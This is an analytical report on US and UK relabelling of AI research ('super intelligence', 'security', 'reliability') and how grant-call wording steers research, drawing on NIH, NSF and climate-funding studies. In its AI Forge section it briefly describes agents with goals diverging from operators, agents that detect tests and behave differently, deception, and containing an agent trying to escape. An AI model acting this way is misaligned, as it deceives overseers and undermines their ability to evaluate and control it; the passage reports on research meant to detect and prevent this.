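Trump told the General Assembly that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social media platform, to choose between two replacements. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" and the rest to "superior intelligence". The order cites no other consultation.

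The law firm Wiley told its clients in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order requires agencies to use the new term in correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy papers and other non-statutory documents, to the "maximum extent permitted by law". The rule applies only to future documents, so existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old wording unless Congress or an agency separately changes them. Trump's order is milder in this respect than NIST's amendment of four months earlier, which changed terms that members had already accepted.

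The order uses "super intelligence" for whatever the law already calls artificial intelligence. The 2020 Act defines that as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people, which is broad enough to include a spam filter. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the technology industry usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. A federal official who follows the order must therefore call a spam filter "super intelligence", but the official's duties towards it stay the same.

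The order changes only the name of the technology, so an office that works on "AI safety" could comply by calling its subject "SI safety".

Some new work did begin under the new term, but it came from separate decisions and did not require the new name. Within a week of the order, Edwards (2026) reported in *Trump Forms 'Super Intelligence Force'* that Trump had created a body to coordinate federal efforts to keep the country's lead in the technology.

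### Compliance, and California's refusal

Agencies changed their most visible wording first. By 8 October 2026, the Department of Energy had retitled a web page from November 2024 *Super Intelligence*, but the file name of its banner image still included "Artificial Intelligence". The same day, Trump called people who used the old term "the enemy". Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026), citing Axios, noted that his own staff were still using it. The White House also published the order on a web page with the menu item "Lead the World in AI".

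The State Department followed one bureau's email with an instruction to all staff. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*, described an internal cable that extended the term "super intelligence" to emails, speeches, websites and official titles. The department exempted legal language and historical records, in line with the limits of Trump's order.

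By early December, Giella found officials "mostly compliant", though some of the largest departments were using both terms. The State Department introduced Pax Silica, its programme to strengthen the AI supply chain, as a "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", but used "AI" four times further down the same page. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance super intelligence for science, and half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names. One was the Multi-agent AI Expert for Subsurface Reasoning and Optimization, or MAESTRO. Renaming a research project may be harder than retitling a web page, because officials may have to consult the researchers and change the project's acronym.

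Trump's order does not bind the states. On 30 September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order requiring state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence" whatever term the federal government used. His office announced it in *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), under the line "Signs executive order declaring the obvious". Like Trump's order, it changed none of the agencies' tasks.

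Newsom also signed several laws that day, and these did create new duties. They were more important than the argument over "AI" and "SI" in the same announcement. Employers may not rely only on AI to discipline or dismiss someone. Developers of software that helps doctors make decisions must take reasonable steps to reduce known or predictable bias. The British institute and NIST's partner agreement no longer covered this kind of bias, but California was now requiring companies to work on it.

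### When new words bring new tasks

One way to test a rewording is to ask whether restoring the old words would change anybody's duties. Restoring "artificial intelligence" to the Department of Energy's web page would change nobody's. If NIST restored "AI safety" to its list of skills, members would still have no assignment on provenance, because NIST deleted that separately. NIST could have made either deletion without the other. The agreement is therefore good evidence that officials changed words and tasks together, but it does not show that one change caused the other.

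Whether a new word affects people's tasks depends more on the kind of document than on the pressure behind the instruction. Trump issued his order in public and denounced people who ignored it, but it applied mainly to documents that describe work. NIST's agreement attracted much less attention, but it set out what members were supposed to contribute. A new word is most likely to affect tasks when people use the document to decide what to do, as with a list of assignments, a condition for membership or a legal definition.

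The "super intelligence" order could also still change agencies' tasks through the legal definition of AI. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, ending on 28 November, to propose a definition for Congress, including possible changes to the existing definition of AI. Wiley expected the proposal to affect the 2020 Act, the CHIPS and Science Act, and the laws that authorise NIST's work on AI standards and research at the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. If Congress adopted the current definition under a new name, those programmes could continue unchanged. If it limited the term to systems that outperform people and used that term to set the agencies' duties, those duties might no longer cover simpler software, including a program that scores benefit claims and treats some groups unfairly.

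Congress may not adopt the term "super intelligence" (SI) for AI. On 1 December, Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, guaranteed that from 2027 Congress would not call AI "SI", except for a frontier language model at or near superintelligence. That use of the term is much closer to the industry's than to Trump's. If Congress wrote it into law, "super intelligence" would describe a small class of very capable systems, and Congress could give agencies duties that apply only to them.

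## Grant calls: how the wording of a call selects research

Researchers often choose their next project after reading a grant call, so a change of wording in a call is more likely to affect their work than a change on a website. The word "safety" has mattered less than the topic lists and scope rules in the calls. The American programme that grew out of President Trump's AI Action Plan does not use the word, yet its topics are closer to alignment than most of what the US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded as "safety" in 2023. In Britain, the AI Security Institute led an alignment fund several times larger than the safety grants it had offered under its old name. Research on bias, misinformation and most other social effects fared worse in both countries.

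### From topic list to award

In February 2023, NSF published *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, a call offering $20 million over two years for research on systems with machine-learning components. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that treats advanced AI as a potential source of serious risk, recommended $5 million towards it. Michael Littman of NSF told Federal News Network that software should remain safe as it adapts to new data, and the network compared the programme's aim with the safety of bridges and aeroplanes.

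NSF counted robustness, reliability under uncertainty, resilience to rare extreme events and safe behaviour in unfamiliar settings as kinds of safety. It excluded proposals to make a system safer merely by making it more accurate at standard tasks, and proposals to secure systems against adversaries.

The rule about adversaries did more to select research than the programme's title did. A team studying how an image classifier copes with fog and a team studying how it copes with an attacker who alters the images would both call their subject robustness, and they might use much the same mathematics, but only the team studying fog could apply. NSF may have made the rule just to divide work between programmes. Its Safety, Security, and Privacy of Open-Source Ecosystems programme has "safety" in its title but funds what most people would call security. It gave eight teams up to $1.5 million each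 to deal with code vulnerabilities, supply-chain attacks and insider threats.

Researchers read a call and decide whether their work fits it. A 2023 NSF call required every proposal to include a section headed "Safety Plan", and NSF returned any proposal that lacked one without review. Applicants had to state the conditions under which their system would be safe and describe how to establish the extent of its safety. The same teams could have completed the section if NSF had called it a "Reliability Plan" and kept the instructions.

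A list of topics is harder for researchers to get round. In June 2026 the University of Colorado Boulder gathered material for AI Forge, the programme that came out of the Action Plan. CU Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* (2026) asked the university's researchers which of the programme's three subjects their work supported: interpretability (working out why a model behaves as it does), control, or robustness against attack. Auditing hiring software for racial bias doesn't clearly fit any of the three.

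Funders' statistics don't count people who decide not to apply after reading a call. Many will have read only the title, a summary and some topic headings, so the call's wording probably affects them more than it affects reviewers, who at NSF could read 15 pages about the project itself.

The best figures on reviewing come from the Alignment Project, an international fund that the UK institute launched in July 2025. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed each for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. Those applicants worked with the institute on their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60. About 700 of the roughly 740 rejections therefore came at the first sift,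 where relevance was one of five criteria, but the figures don't show how many of those applications failed on relevance.

Reviewers can also fund a project whose title suggests excluded research. The University of Virginia won one of NSF's safety grants for a project with "adversarial" in its title, even though the call barred security research. The project's "adversarial scenarios" were rare but realistic road situations that might make a self-driving car fail, and they did not involve an attacker.

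Awards show later applicants what a funder likes. NSF announced its first 11 safety projects, worth $10.9 million, in autumn 2023, so anyone preparing a proposal for the January 2024 deadline could see them. Five of the 11 summaries concerned robots, vehicles, power systems or other autonomous systems, and only Harvard's mentioned generative AI. The call had also been open to work on general-purpose models, but a researcher who studied chatbots could reasonably have concluded from the list that NSF preferred autonomous systems. Open Philanthropy, which co-funded the program, had classed its contribution as work on risks from advanced AI. Even a co-funder, then, could not be sure that the word "safety" would attract mainly the projects it cared about most.

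### The calls compared

Philanthropies had less reason than agencies to avoid the word "safety". One philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, announced its first AI safety projects on 11 February 2025, the day of Vice-President Vance's speech in Paris. Its *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) called the field essential and underfunded, though the summary under the headline promised "reliable and robust AI systems".

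| Call | Stated aim | Topics invited | Sum | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, US, 2023 | Systems with rigorous evidence of their safety | Robustness, rare events, monitoring, interpreting models; no work on adversaries | $20 million, up to $1.5 million a project | Safety |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants, UK, October 2024 | Protecting the social systems and infrastructure that use AI | Risks in particular sectors, tracking use and misuse | About 20 grants of £200,000 | Safety, resilience |
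| AI Safety Science, Schmidt Sciences, awards of February 2025 | Understanding the safety properties of AI systems | Methods for testing and evaluating models | $10 million, 27 projects | Safety, reliable, robust |
| Challenge Fund, UK, March 2025 | Answering open questions in AI security and safety | Safeguards, control, alignment, societal resilience | £5 million, up to £200,000 a project | Security, safety |
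| Alignment Project, UK, July 2025 | Keeping advanced AI under human control | Control and alignment, from many disciplines | £27 million after later pledges, up to £1 million a project | Alignment, safety, security |
| AI Forge, US, June 2026 | Making AI dependable enough for national security | Interpretability, control, adversarial robustness | Up to $1.5 million a project in the first cycle | Security, reliability |

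The sums are not strictly comparable, because the Alignment Project pools money from several governments, companies and charities, while the Challenge Fund uses only the institute's. The topics are more informative, and the largest change is in the treatment of adversaries. NSF excluded adversaries in 2023, but they make up a third of the AI Forge list.

### The Action Plan and AI Forge

In July 2025 the White House gave a practical reason for funding this research. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA's unofficial copy, 2025) notes that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. This makes the model's behaviour hard to predict, and so makes it hard to use in defence or anywhere else where lives are at stake. The White House therefore recommended a programme on interpretability, control and robustness under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in collaboration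 with NSF and the US institute. It also recommended including the same three subjects in the next national plan for AI research, and holding a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, control and security flaws.

Safety researchers could accept the programme even if they did not accept the reason for it. Joe O'Brien, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, called the passage "great to see" and asked for more work on "AI security and reliability", such as interactions between several AI agents, a subject DARPA later included.

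DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) sets out 15 research challenges, five for each of the Action Plan's subjects. DARPA wrote them without using the word "safety", although it does mention "unsafe tool invocation" by AI agents. Several are standard problems in alignment research:

- A model may learn a goal that works in training but leads to catastrophic failure in a new situation. DARPA wants models that recognise the limits of their own competence and stop to ask a person when the stakes are high.
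- An agent's learned goals may differ from its operator's. Researchers are to design sandboxes, which are restricted environments for running software, on the assumption that the agent inside may not be trustworthy.
- A capable agent may notice that it is being tested and behave differently. DARPA wants tests that can detect deception and gradual changes in an agent's goals.

NSF had mentioned the same problem in a single phrase in 2023, when it listed "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the failures its grantees should prevent. DARPA discussed the problem over several pages, and readers who knew the field recognised it. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers, described the call as a step towards getting "alignment research" into government and military use.

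The new vocabulary left some doubt about what "control" meant. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing that January, explained it as keeping AI systems in human control. Five months later, DARPA's subtitle for the same subject was "Ensuring Reliable Performance". The subtitle fits research on making an agent follow instructions more consistently, while the committee's explanation fits research on containing an agent that is trying to escape. DARPA's longer descriptions allow both, so the ambiguity does not disadvantage applicants who read beyond the headings.

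The national security purpose has a clearer effect on who can take part. GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website, lists the rules in *About AI Forge*. Only American universities and military academies can apply, and only US citizens and permanent residents can lead a project or be its deputy leader. A foreign researcher on a work visa can be a technical lead after extra paperwork and approval. NSF's 2023 call was also open to non-profit research laboratories, and it barred only employees of its two philanthropic partners from taking part.

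Each university may submit one abstract per cycle, on one challenge, and an administrator must endorse it. A university with good teams in both interpretability and robustness has to choose between them before applying. Selected teams pitch in person or online to a governing council, and winners have 12 months to produce results. DARPA plans to revise the list of challenges every six months, so a change of wording could reach applicants much faster than under a typical grant programme. NSF's safety grants, by contrast, ran for up to four years, so some projects from the 2023 round could still have "safety" funding in 2027.

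In August 2026 the AI Forge website listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. No awards had been made, so it was too early to tell whether the judges preferred the alignment problems on the list or the more conventional engineering.

The government has also put large sums into research meant to use AI or build more of it. The House committee's examples include up to $100 million from NSF for laboratories that scientists can operate remotely with AI, and $75 million towards open models for science. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counted 297 projects in the first year of its AI for science programme. These programmes did not replace NSF's safety call, and their budgets would probably have been much larger than the call's, whatever its name.

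### What "reliability" favours

A common measure of reliability is the share of tasks that a system completes correctly. It weights every failure equally, so it directs attention towards common faults and away from rare disasters.

Take an AI agent that sends instructions to a power grid. One instruction in 100 contains a minor error that costs £10 to correct. One in ten million causes a blackout that costs £100 million. The expected cost of each fault is its probability multiplied by the damage:

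- minor errors: 1/100 × £10 = £0.10 per instruction
- blackouts: 1/10,000,000 × £100,000,000 = £10 per instruction

Fixing the minor errors would raise the agent's success rate by one percentage point. Fixing the blackouts would raise it by only 0.00001 of a point but would prevent a hundred times as much expected damage. A reviewer who scored proposals by their likely effect on reliability would wrongly choose the one that fixes the minor errors.

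Rare faults are also hard to find by ordinary testing. If testers see no failures in *n* independent trials, they can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To rule out a blackout rate of one in ten million, they would need about 30 million trials without a blackout. A team with a 12-month grant would have good reason to study the minor errors instead, which would show up within a few hundred trials.

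A funder can correct for this in the text of the call. DARPA asks for ways to estimate "the risk of rare but catastrophic failures instead of just average-case performance", under a heading about reliable performance. In 2023 NSF listed resilience to "tail-risks" (rare and extreme outcomes) separately from reliability. NSF also ruled out work that improved safety only through better accuracy, which kept out teams whose main interest was a higher average score. DARPA's list has no such rule, so more depends on the judges.

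The Action Plan's section on evaluations is worded less carefully. It describes them as a way to measure "performance and reliability" in regulated industries, and suggests testbeds in farming, transport and health care. An agency that followed this wording would mostly fund tests of ordinary use. These tests are useful, since a medical system that often misreads scans will hurt patients. The Plan also deals with weapons and cyber risks elsewhere. But a funder with a single evaluation programme might make "reliability" its only criterion and assume that this covers the worst cases.

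### Britain: from systemic safety to alignment

The UK institute offered its first grants in 2024, before it dropped "safety" from its name. UK AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* argued that the risks of AI depend on the systems and infrastructure around a model as well as on the model. C2D3's *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, a notice from a research centre at Cambridge, lists the grants as £200,000 for 12 months. According to Research Connect's *First Call of Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants to Open Soon*, the institute expected applications from computer scientists and from people interested in digital media, education, the democratic process and the economy. *Systemic AI Safety Grants scheme* (2024) gives the closing date as 26 November, less than three months before the renaming.

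The institute selected 20 projects, according to UK AISI's *Grants*, and had planned larger awards on the same theme in later rounds. Its next fund, worth £5 million, had a different theme. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* introduced it on 5 March 2025, 19 days after ministers announced the institute's new name, and said it would reinforce the institute's "renewed security focus". Officials wanted "clear, tangible security solutions".

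The list of topics was milder than the announcement. Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund* lists four priorities: safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. Only safeguards, which are protections against misuse, necessarily involve a hostile person. In the same press release, Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, called alignment and human oversight key questions in "technical AI safety". The institute also welcomed proposals on other subjects within its remit. Ministers had just removed bias from that remit, so the institute could discourage applications on bias without mentioning it in the call.

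Four months later the institute launched the Alignment Project with just over £15 million, and described the same research differently to different readers. Every applicant faced the same two questions, set out in UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*: how to stop AI systems from taking actions that threaten "our collective security", and how to design systems that don't attempt them. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, a post on LessWrong, invited researchers to join in "advancing AI safety". The post also explained that staff had deliberately chosen areas they thought the AI safety community underrated, so they were using the topic list to steer the field. The UK government's *The Alignment Project*, on its general grants website, promised systems that are "beneficial, reliable and remain under human control".

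By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* justified the fund in yet another way, as a way to build public trust and so persuade people to adopt AI. The average award was about £450,000, more than twice that of a systemic safety grant.

The 60 funded projects include work that a strict reading of "security" would have excluded because it does not need a human adversary. For example, LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The checker is trained to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk of hidden aims. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of rules and incentives to AI systems,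 including the question of what a system should remember or forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

Canada funded part of the same round under the older word, "safety". Amii (2026), an AI research institute in Alberta, announced that two of its fellows had won grants for projects on trustworthiness and security through the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme. Four Canadian researchers received money this way. Their work was part of both a "safety" institute's programme in Canada and a "security" institute's fund in Britain, and the difference in wording seems unlikely to have affected it.

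The Alignment Project has not yet become a regular source of money. In February ministers expected a second round to open in the summer. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, by August the institute had closed applications and thought a similar programme "unlikely" in 2026, though it expected to run other academic grants. It did not explain the change there. A researcher who had moved into alignment because of the first round would have had to look elsewhere for funding, even though the label had not changed.

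### Which topics kept their place

Interpretability gained the most prominence in the American calls. In 2023 NSF mentioned it as something that safety might require "in some instances", and by 2026 it was one of DARPA's three main subjects. Robustness remained a subject and expanded to include deliberate attacks. Nearly all the calls include some form of model testing. Research on these subjects is as useful to a government that wants to use AI in weapons and intelligence as to one that fears AI, because both need to know what a model will do.

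Bias was a minor concern even in NSF's 2023 call, which did not list fairness among its kinds of safety, although it gave criminal justice as an example setting. Of the 11 projects NSF funded that year, one, at UCLA and the University of Illinois, included preventing "bias and discrimination" among its expected benefits. DARPA's 15 challenges include neither criminal justice nor discrimination. They define good behaviour mostly by the operator's intentions rather than the interests of other people affected, such as someone a system wrongly flags as a threat.

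Misinformation has an even smaller part in the American list. DARPA wants to know where the code, data and models inside an AI system come from, but the list has no equivalent of the work on tracing the origin of images and other content that NIST dropped from its partner agreement in 2025.

Social research fared better in Britain, though partly by shifting from the effects of AI on society to the behaviour of AI systems. In 2024 an economist could apply for a systemic safety grant to study how AI might disrupt a market. In February 2026 economists won money from the Alignment Project to study how incentives might constrain AI systems. Some research on AI's social effects could still get up to £200,000 a project from the Challenge Fund, under its priority of societal resilience.

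These comparisons cover only what funders invited, and a topic dropped from one call may be funded through another. Who writes a call may also matter more than the words they use. DARPA drew up its challenges after a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies, and conversations with the Action Plan's authors. That group would probably have left out hiring discrimination even if the programme's name had included the word "safety".

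## What researchers do when funders change their labels

When a funder changes its vocabulary, researchers who still want its money can reword their proposals and do the same work, or they can change the work. Evidence about which they choose comes mainly from American health, climate and economics research, where politicians have attacked particular subjects and words since at least 2003. Rewording was more common, but a sizeable minority of researchers also altered or dropped studies. Rewording seems to have given little protection when officials objected to the subject itself.

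### Rewording and changing the work

After Donald Trump's first election victory, members of an aircraft research consortium feared that mentioning carbon emissions would keep them from winning a grant, so they wrote of "electrical propulsion challenges and opportunities" instead. According to Aerospace America, the five-year project still aimed to cut emissions by moving to electric propulsion, and the consortium won its $10 million in April 2017.

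*The Chilling Effect* (Kempner, 2008) describes a sexuality researcher who gave up studies of single men and women with minority sexual preferences and chose to study sexual health in monogamous, married heterosexual couples instead. Both projects could be labelled "sexual health", but they would produce knowledge about different people.

Ethan Roberts, a technician and union president at a US Department of Agriculture (USDA) laboratory, told Grist (2026) that when his colleagues write about weather and soybean disease, they describe what the disease does under certain conditions but avoid writing that the conditions cause it. The field trials might be identical, but a reader of the results would learn less about the climate.

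Researchers can also look elsewhere for money or spend what they have differently. Laudel (2023), in *Researchers' responses to their funding situation*, sorts their strategies into four groups: changing the resource environment, acquiring resources, using resources, and adapting the content of research. Rewording a proposal is one way to acquire resources. But Laudel argues that all these strategies affect how research is done and what it studies, so a researcher who means only to change the wording may end up with a somewhat different project.

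### The cost of changing topic

Rewording a proposal may take an afternoon, but moving to a new topic takes far more work. The extra money or effort required is called the switching cost. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated this cost with data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which runs open grant competitions but also sets money aside for requests for applications on particular topics. He compared the text of these requests with scientists' earlier publications, then estimated how much the similarity between the two and the size of the budget affected scientists' decisions to apply.

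How closely a scientist's work matched a request mattered much more than money. Being in the top one percent for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). An earlier version of the paper, whose abstract is quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that NIH would have to quadruple funding, adding about $1 million a year, to move a scientist's work by one standard deviation.

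One standard deviation is a small distance between research topics. In an online appendix, Myers imagines a virologist who has tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A dengue vaccine trial in the same species would be an unusually close next project, while a DNA vaccine against an immunodeficiency virus in monkeys would be about as close as the average project. Myers estimates that the virologist would choose the immunodeficiency project over the dengue trial only if it offered four times the expected money. Scientists are reluctant to switch partly because they may need new equipment, and a single laboratory instrument can cost more than $100,000. Their specialised knowledge and preferences also discourage them from changing topics.

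A funder that retitles a call and offers the same money should therefore expect mostly reworded proposals. But Myers studied scientists who were offered extra money and could usually turn it down and carry on as before. A funder that stops paying for the old topic leaves researchers to choose between a new topic and no grant. Trent Ford, the state climatologist for Illinois, told Grist that he gave in and avoided the term "climate change" because a grant could determine whether a graduate student got paid.

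Researchers in highly competitive funding systems tend to fit their agendas to funding programmes and avoid risky projects, according to evidence cited in Serrano Velarde's *The Way We Ask for Money* (2018). *Maneuvering through a Changing Funding Terrain* compares two groups of biomedical researchers at a Danish public university, one that had gained from private money and one that had lost out as funding changed. The researchers felt considerable pressure to adapt their research as competition rose and money went to fewer specialties.

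Paying scientists to change research direction may still be worth the extra cost, since Myers found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants. A funder that wants different research can get it, but has to do more than change its vocabulary.

### How closely funders check

If reviewers or politicians look only for certain words, a researcher can satisfy them with synonyms. Many health researchers did this after members of Congress attacked NIH grants in 2003. Republicans questioned several grants, mostly on sexual behaviour, and a committee employee then mistakenly sent NIH a list of more than 250. NIH reviewed every grant on the list, judged them all scientifically sound, and withdrew none.

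In 2005 and 2006, Kempner interviewed 30 of the researchers involved, then surveyed all 162 and received 82 replies. Most of those she studied assumed that a lobbying group had found their grants by searching a public database for keywords. Of the survey respondents, 51 percent later removed "red flag" words from the titles and abstracts of NIH applications. One wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". NIH's own project officers often recommended removing such words.

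Fewer researchers changed the research itself. Seven percent reframed their studies, for instance by avoiding stigmatised groups, and 17 percent dropped studies or chose not to renew them. Four of the 82 changed their careers. These figures are high for a controversy in which nobody lost a grant. However, they describe people whom politicians had singled out, and half of that group did not reply. Researchers who had only read about the attack may have reacted less.

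Climate researchers reworded their grants in 2017 without any clear instruction to do so. NPR's *Climate scientists watch their words hoping to stave off funding cuts* (2017) analysed summaries of NSF grants, and WBUR's article of the same title reports that 40 percent fewer mentioned "climate change" that year. Terms such as "extreme weather" became slightly more common. Several scientists told NPR that they had avoided the phrase "climate change" or advised students who did, but they had seen no direct political interference in NSF's choice of which grants to fund.

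NPR also heard that NSF officers had encouraged some scientists to remove the phrase from public descriptions after approving their projects. Removing it probably didn't change the work, because reviewers had already accepted the research plan. The overall count is harder to interpret, because NSF might have funded less climate research and the phrase was already in decline. Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, noted that the number of grants containing it had fallen from 783 in 2009 to 520 in 2016.

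US agencies checked the wording of grants and agreements much more systematically in 2025. In February, NPR (2025) reported that NSF was searching tens of thousands of grants for hundreds of terms related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). In March, managers at USDA's research service told staff to avoid submitting agreements that contained any of more than 100 words and phrases, about a third of them directly about climate change. The same month, NIH told its officers to have "DEI language" removed from awards that did not support DEI activities.

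In *Still funded, no longer counted*, Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026) followed 37,790 continuing NIH awards through these reviews. They used a later list of 235 terms to identify 5,461 summaries that contained words of the kind NIH objected to. Within a year, 39.7 percent of these summaries had lost every such term, compared with 0.08 percent the year before. The share was highest, at 54.6 percent, for awards NIH issued more than 90 days late, compared with 27.8 percent for those issued on time.

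A study in the *BMJ*, described in BMJ Group's *Diversity language in US medical research agency grants declined 25% since 2024*, found the same pattern with a different list of words. In 1,967 pairs of summaries of the same grants, diversity words disappeared in 2025 at ten times the rate of other words. In new grants, the study found the sharpest fall in November 2024, before Trump returned to office. Applicants may have anticipated him, but part of the early fall may come from later editing, because Xie and colleagues found that people also revised summaries of awards that NIH had issued before his inauguration.

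NIH's checks could be very literal. An employee told Government Executive (2026) that the phrase "diverse perspectives" in a grant report would require either a written justification or a synonym, such as "various perspectives". Making that substitution would not require redesigning a study. Yet reviewers did not delete every match. Only 2.4 percent of summaries in which all the listed terms were incidental, as in "a minority of cells", lost them.

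Synonyms work less well when officials object to the subject itself. NIH terminated roughly 2,200 grants in 2025, according to CIDRAP's *NIH grant terminations had outsized effect on minority researchers, data suggest* (2026). Xie and colleagues found recorded terminations for 46.7 percent of awards that named sexual and gender minorities, against 4.8 percent of all awards. NIH may since have reinstated most of the terminated awards. After adjusting for the number of listed words, the NIH institute and the type of grant, they found that the termination rate was still 37.8 percentage points higher for awards naming sexual and gender minorities, compared with 3.2 points higher for awards naming Hispanic populations. Removing a few words would probably not have saved many of the projects on sexual and gender minorities.

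### Evidence that the work changed

Xie and colleagues first had reviewers compare the old and new summaries of 70 projects that no longer named a racial or ethnic group. In 49, the edit recast an aim, outcome or other part of the study that concerned the group. In 20, it changed only the wording, and one summary was entirely rewritten. Because a grant summary is a poor record of what happens in the laboratory, they also looked for other evidence.

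They then checked clinical trials linked to the awards, across several kinds of population. New trials naming the population were about as common where the summary had dropped the name (6.4 percent of cases) as where the summary was unchanged (6.2 percent). But of 45 existing trials whose entry criteria had named the population, seven stopped naming it after the summary did, compared with five of 105 where the summary was unchanged. The descriptions plainly changed, and the funded researchers may have begun to change whom they studied, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

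Economics working papers provide a way to study research that the government had no power to edit. For *Science under Threat?*, Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) collected 28,081 of these papers, released between January 2020 and June 2026. They searched for 197 terms that federal agencies had reportedly flagged, and used a language model to separate relevant uses from technical ones, since "equity" in an economics paper may mean shares in a company. They then compared American universities that depend heavily on federal research money with those that depend on it less.

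After the list appeared, the share of papers using flagged terms about gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points at the more dependent universities, relative to the others. That is a fairly large fall, since only about 11 percent of papers in the sample used the terms in this way, but it just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. A simpler comparison of the periods before and after gave a statistically significant fall of 2.7 points. When the economists classified authors by their own university instead of the whole team's, the estimate shrank to 1.2 points and was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

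About half of the fall came from papers whose main question was about gender, race or the environment. That suggests some authors changed what they studied, or at least what they chose to finish and release, since many of the 2025 papers must have been under way before the list existed. Flagged words about the environment became less common but papers on the topic did not, so economists in that field seem to have changed only their language. However, the estimates for individual subjects are imprecise.

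The fall also persisted after Rohner and colleagues excluded papers that acknowledged federal funding, so a word list seems to have affected papers that the government neither paid for nor reviewed. The researchers attribute this mainly to self-censorship, though university administrators may also have pressed staff to be careful.

| Evidence | Did the words change? | Did the work change? |
|---|---|---|
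| Aerospace America: one aircraft consortium, 2017 | Yes | No |
| Kempner: health researchers attacked in 2003 | Yes, for about half | Yes, for about a quarter |
| NPR: NSF climate grants, 2017 | Yes | Not measured; one scientist said that some people had left the field |
| BMJ Group: pairs of NIH summaries, 2024 to 2025 | Yes | Not measured |
| Xie and colleagues: continuing NIH awards, 2024 to 2025 | Yes | Stated aims often did; evidence from trials is unclear |
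| Rohner and colleagues: economics papers, 2020 to 2026 | Yes | Probably, on gender and race; apparently not on the environment |

### How long a label lasts, and who trains under it

Researchers who expect a label to last four years have little reason to buy new equipment for it. Climate researchers could reasonably have treated Trump's first term as temporary. NPR's data showed 520 NSF grants mentioning "climate change" in 2016, and Grist counted 889 in 2023, under President Biden. The two counts may have used different searches, but the phrase evidently survived Trump's first term. In 2025 Grist counted 148, 83 percent fewer than in 2023. Part of the drop came from NSF approving fewer climate grants, and part apparently came from applicants avoiding the phrase.

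Temporary labels can also cause trouble later. A USDA scientist told Grist that officials had cancelled a project on growing plants without soil because its title began with "CC", for climate change. The project had little to do with climate, and the label was there only to "satisfy the previous Biden administration". Ford's team had a milder problem. In late 2024, they included a line in their proposal about talking to a diverse group of farmers because the funder expected it. By the time NSF had reviewed it, they had to promise to talk to "all American farmers" instead.

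Researchers sometimes keep using substitute terms for years. Austin Becker, who studies how ports cope with storms and flooding, began calling his work "coastal resilience" during Trump's first term and told Grist that he had "stuck with that ever since". Edits to NIH project summaries have also lasted so far. A court struck down the agency's directives in June 2025, but of 200 projects whose summaries had dropped a population's name, Xie and colleagues found that only three had restored it by September 2026. Researchers may have been reluctant to restore the names because NIH introduced a new word screen in December 2025.

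A lasting label probably changes a field mainly through its students. An established virologist has a laboratory and a publication record to protect, but a new doctoral student has neither and can start on whichever topic has funding. NIH's targeted grants typically run for four years, according to the American Council on Science and Health's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*. That is long enough to cover much of a doctorate. By the end, the student has skills and papers in the new topic and stays in it for the same reason the supervisor stayed in the old one.

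There is little direct evidence for this. Philip Mote, a climate researcher in Oregon, told NPR in 2017 that some people had left climate research altogether, and NPR reported a worry that talented students might choose software development instead. Rohner and colleagues found no sign that junior economists reacted more than senior ones, but their data end less than a year and a half after the list appeared, before most students who chose a different topic because of it would have finished a thesis.

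### How far the findings carry over to AI safety

These studies did not examine AI safety researchers as a group, so applying their findings to the field means comparing its conditions with those in health, climate and economics. The conditions are more similar for some kinds of safety research than for others.

Many of the new labels require alignment researchers to change little about their work. A team that studies whether an AI agent behaves differently under observation could propose nearly the same experiments to DARPA's "reliability" programme, because DARPA asked for exactly such tests. The team would mostly need to explain how the work is useful to the military, and would have no forbidden subject to hide. Its position is closer to the aircraft consortium's than to that of the health researchers whose subjects Congress attacked.

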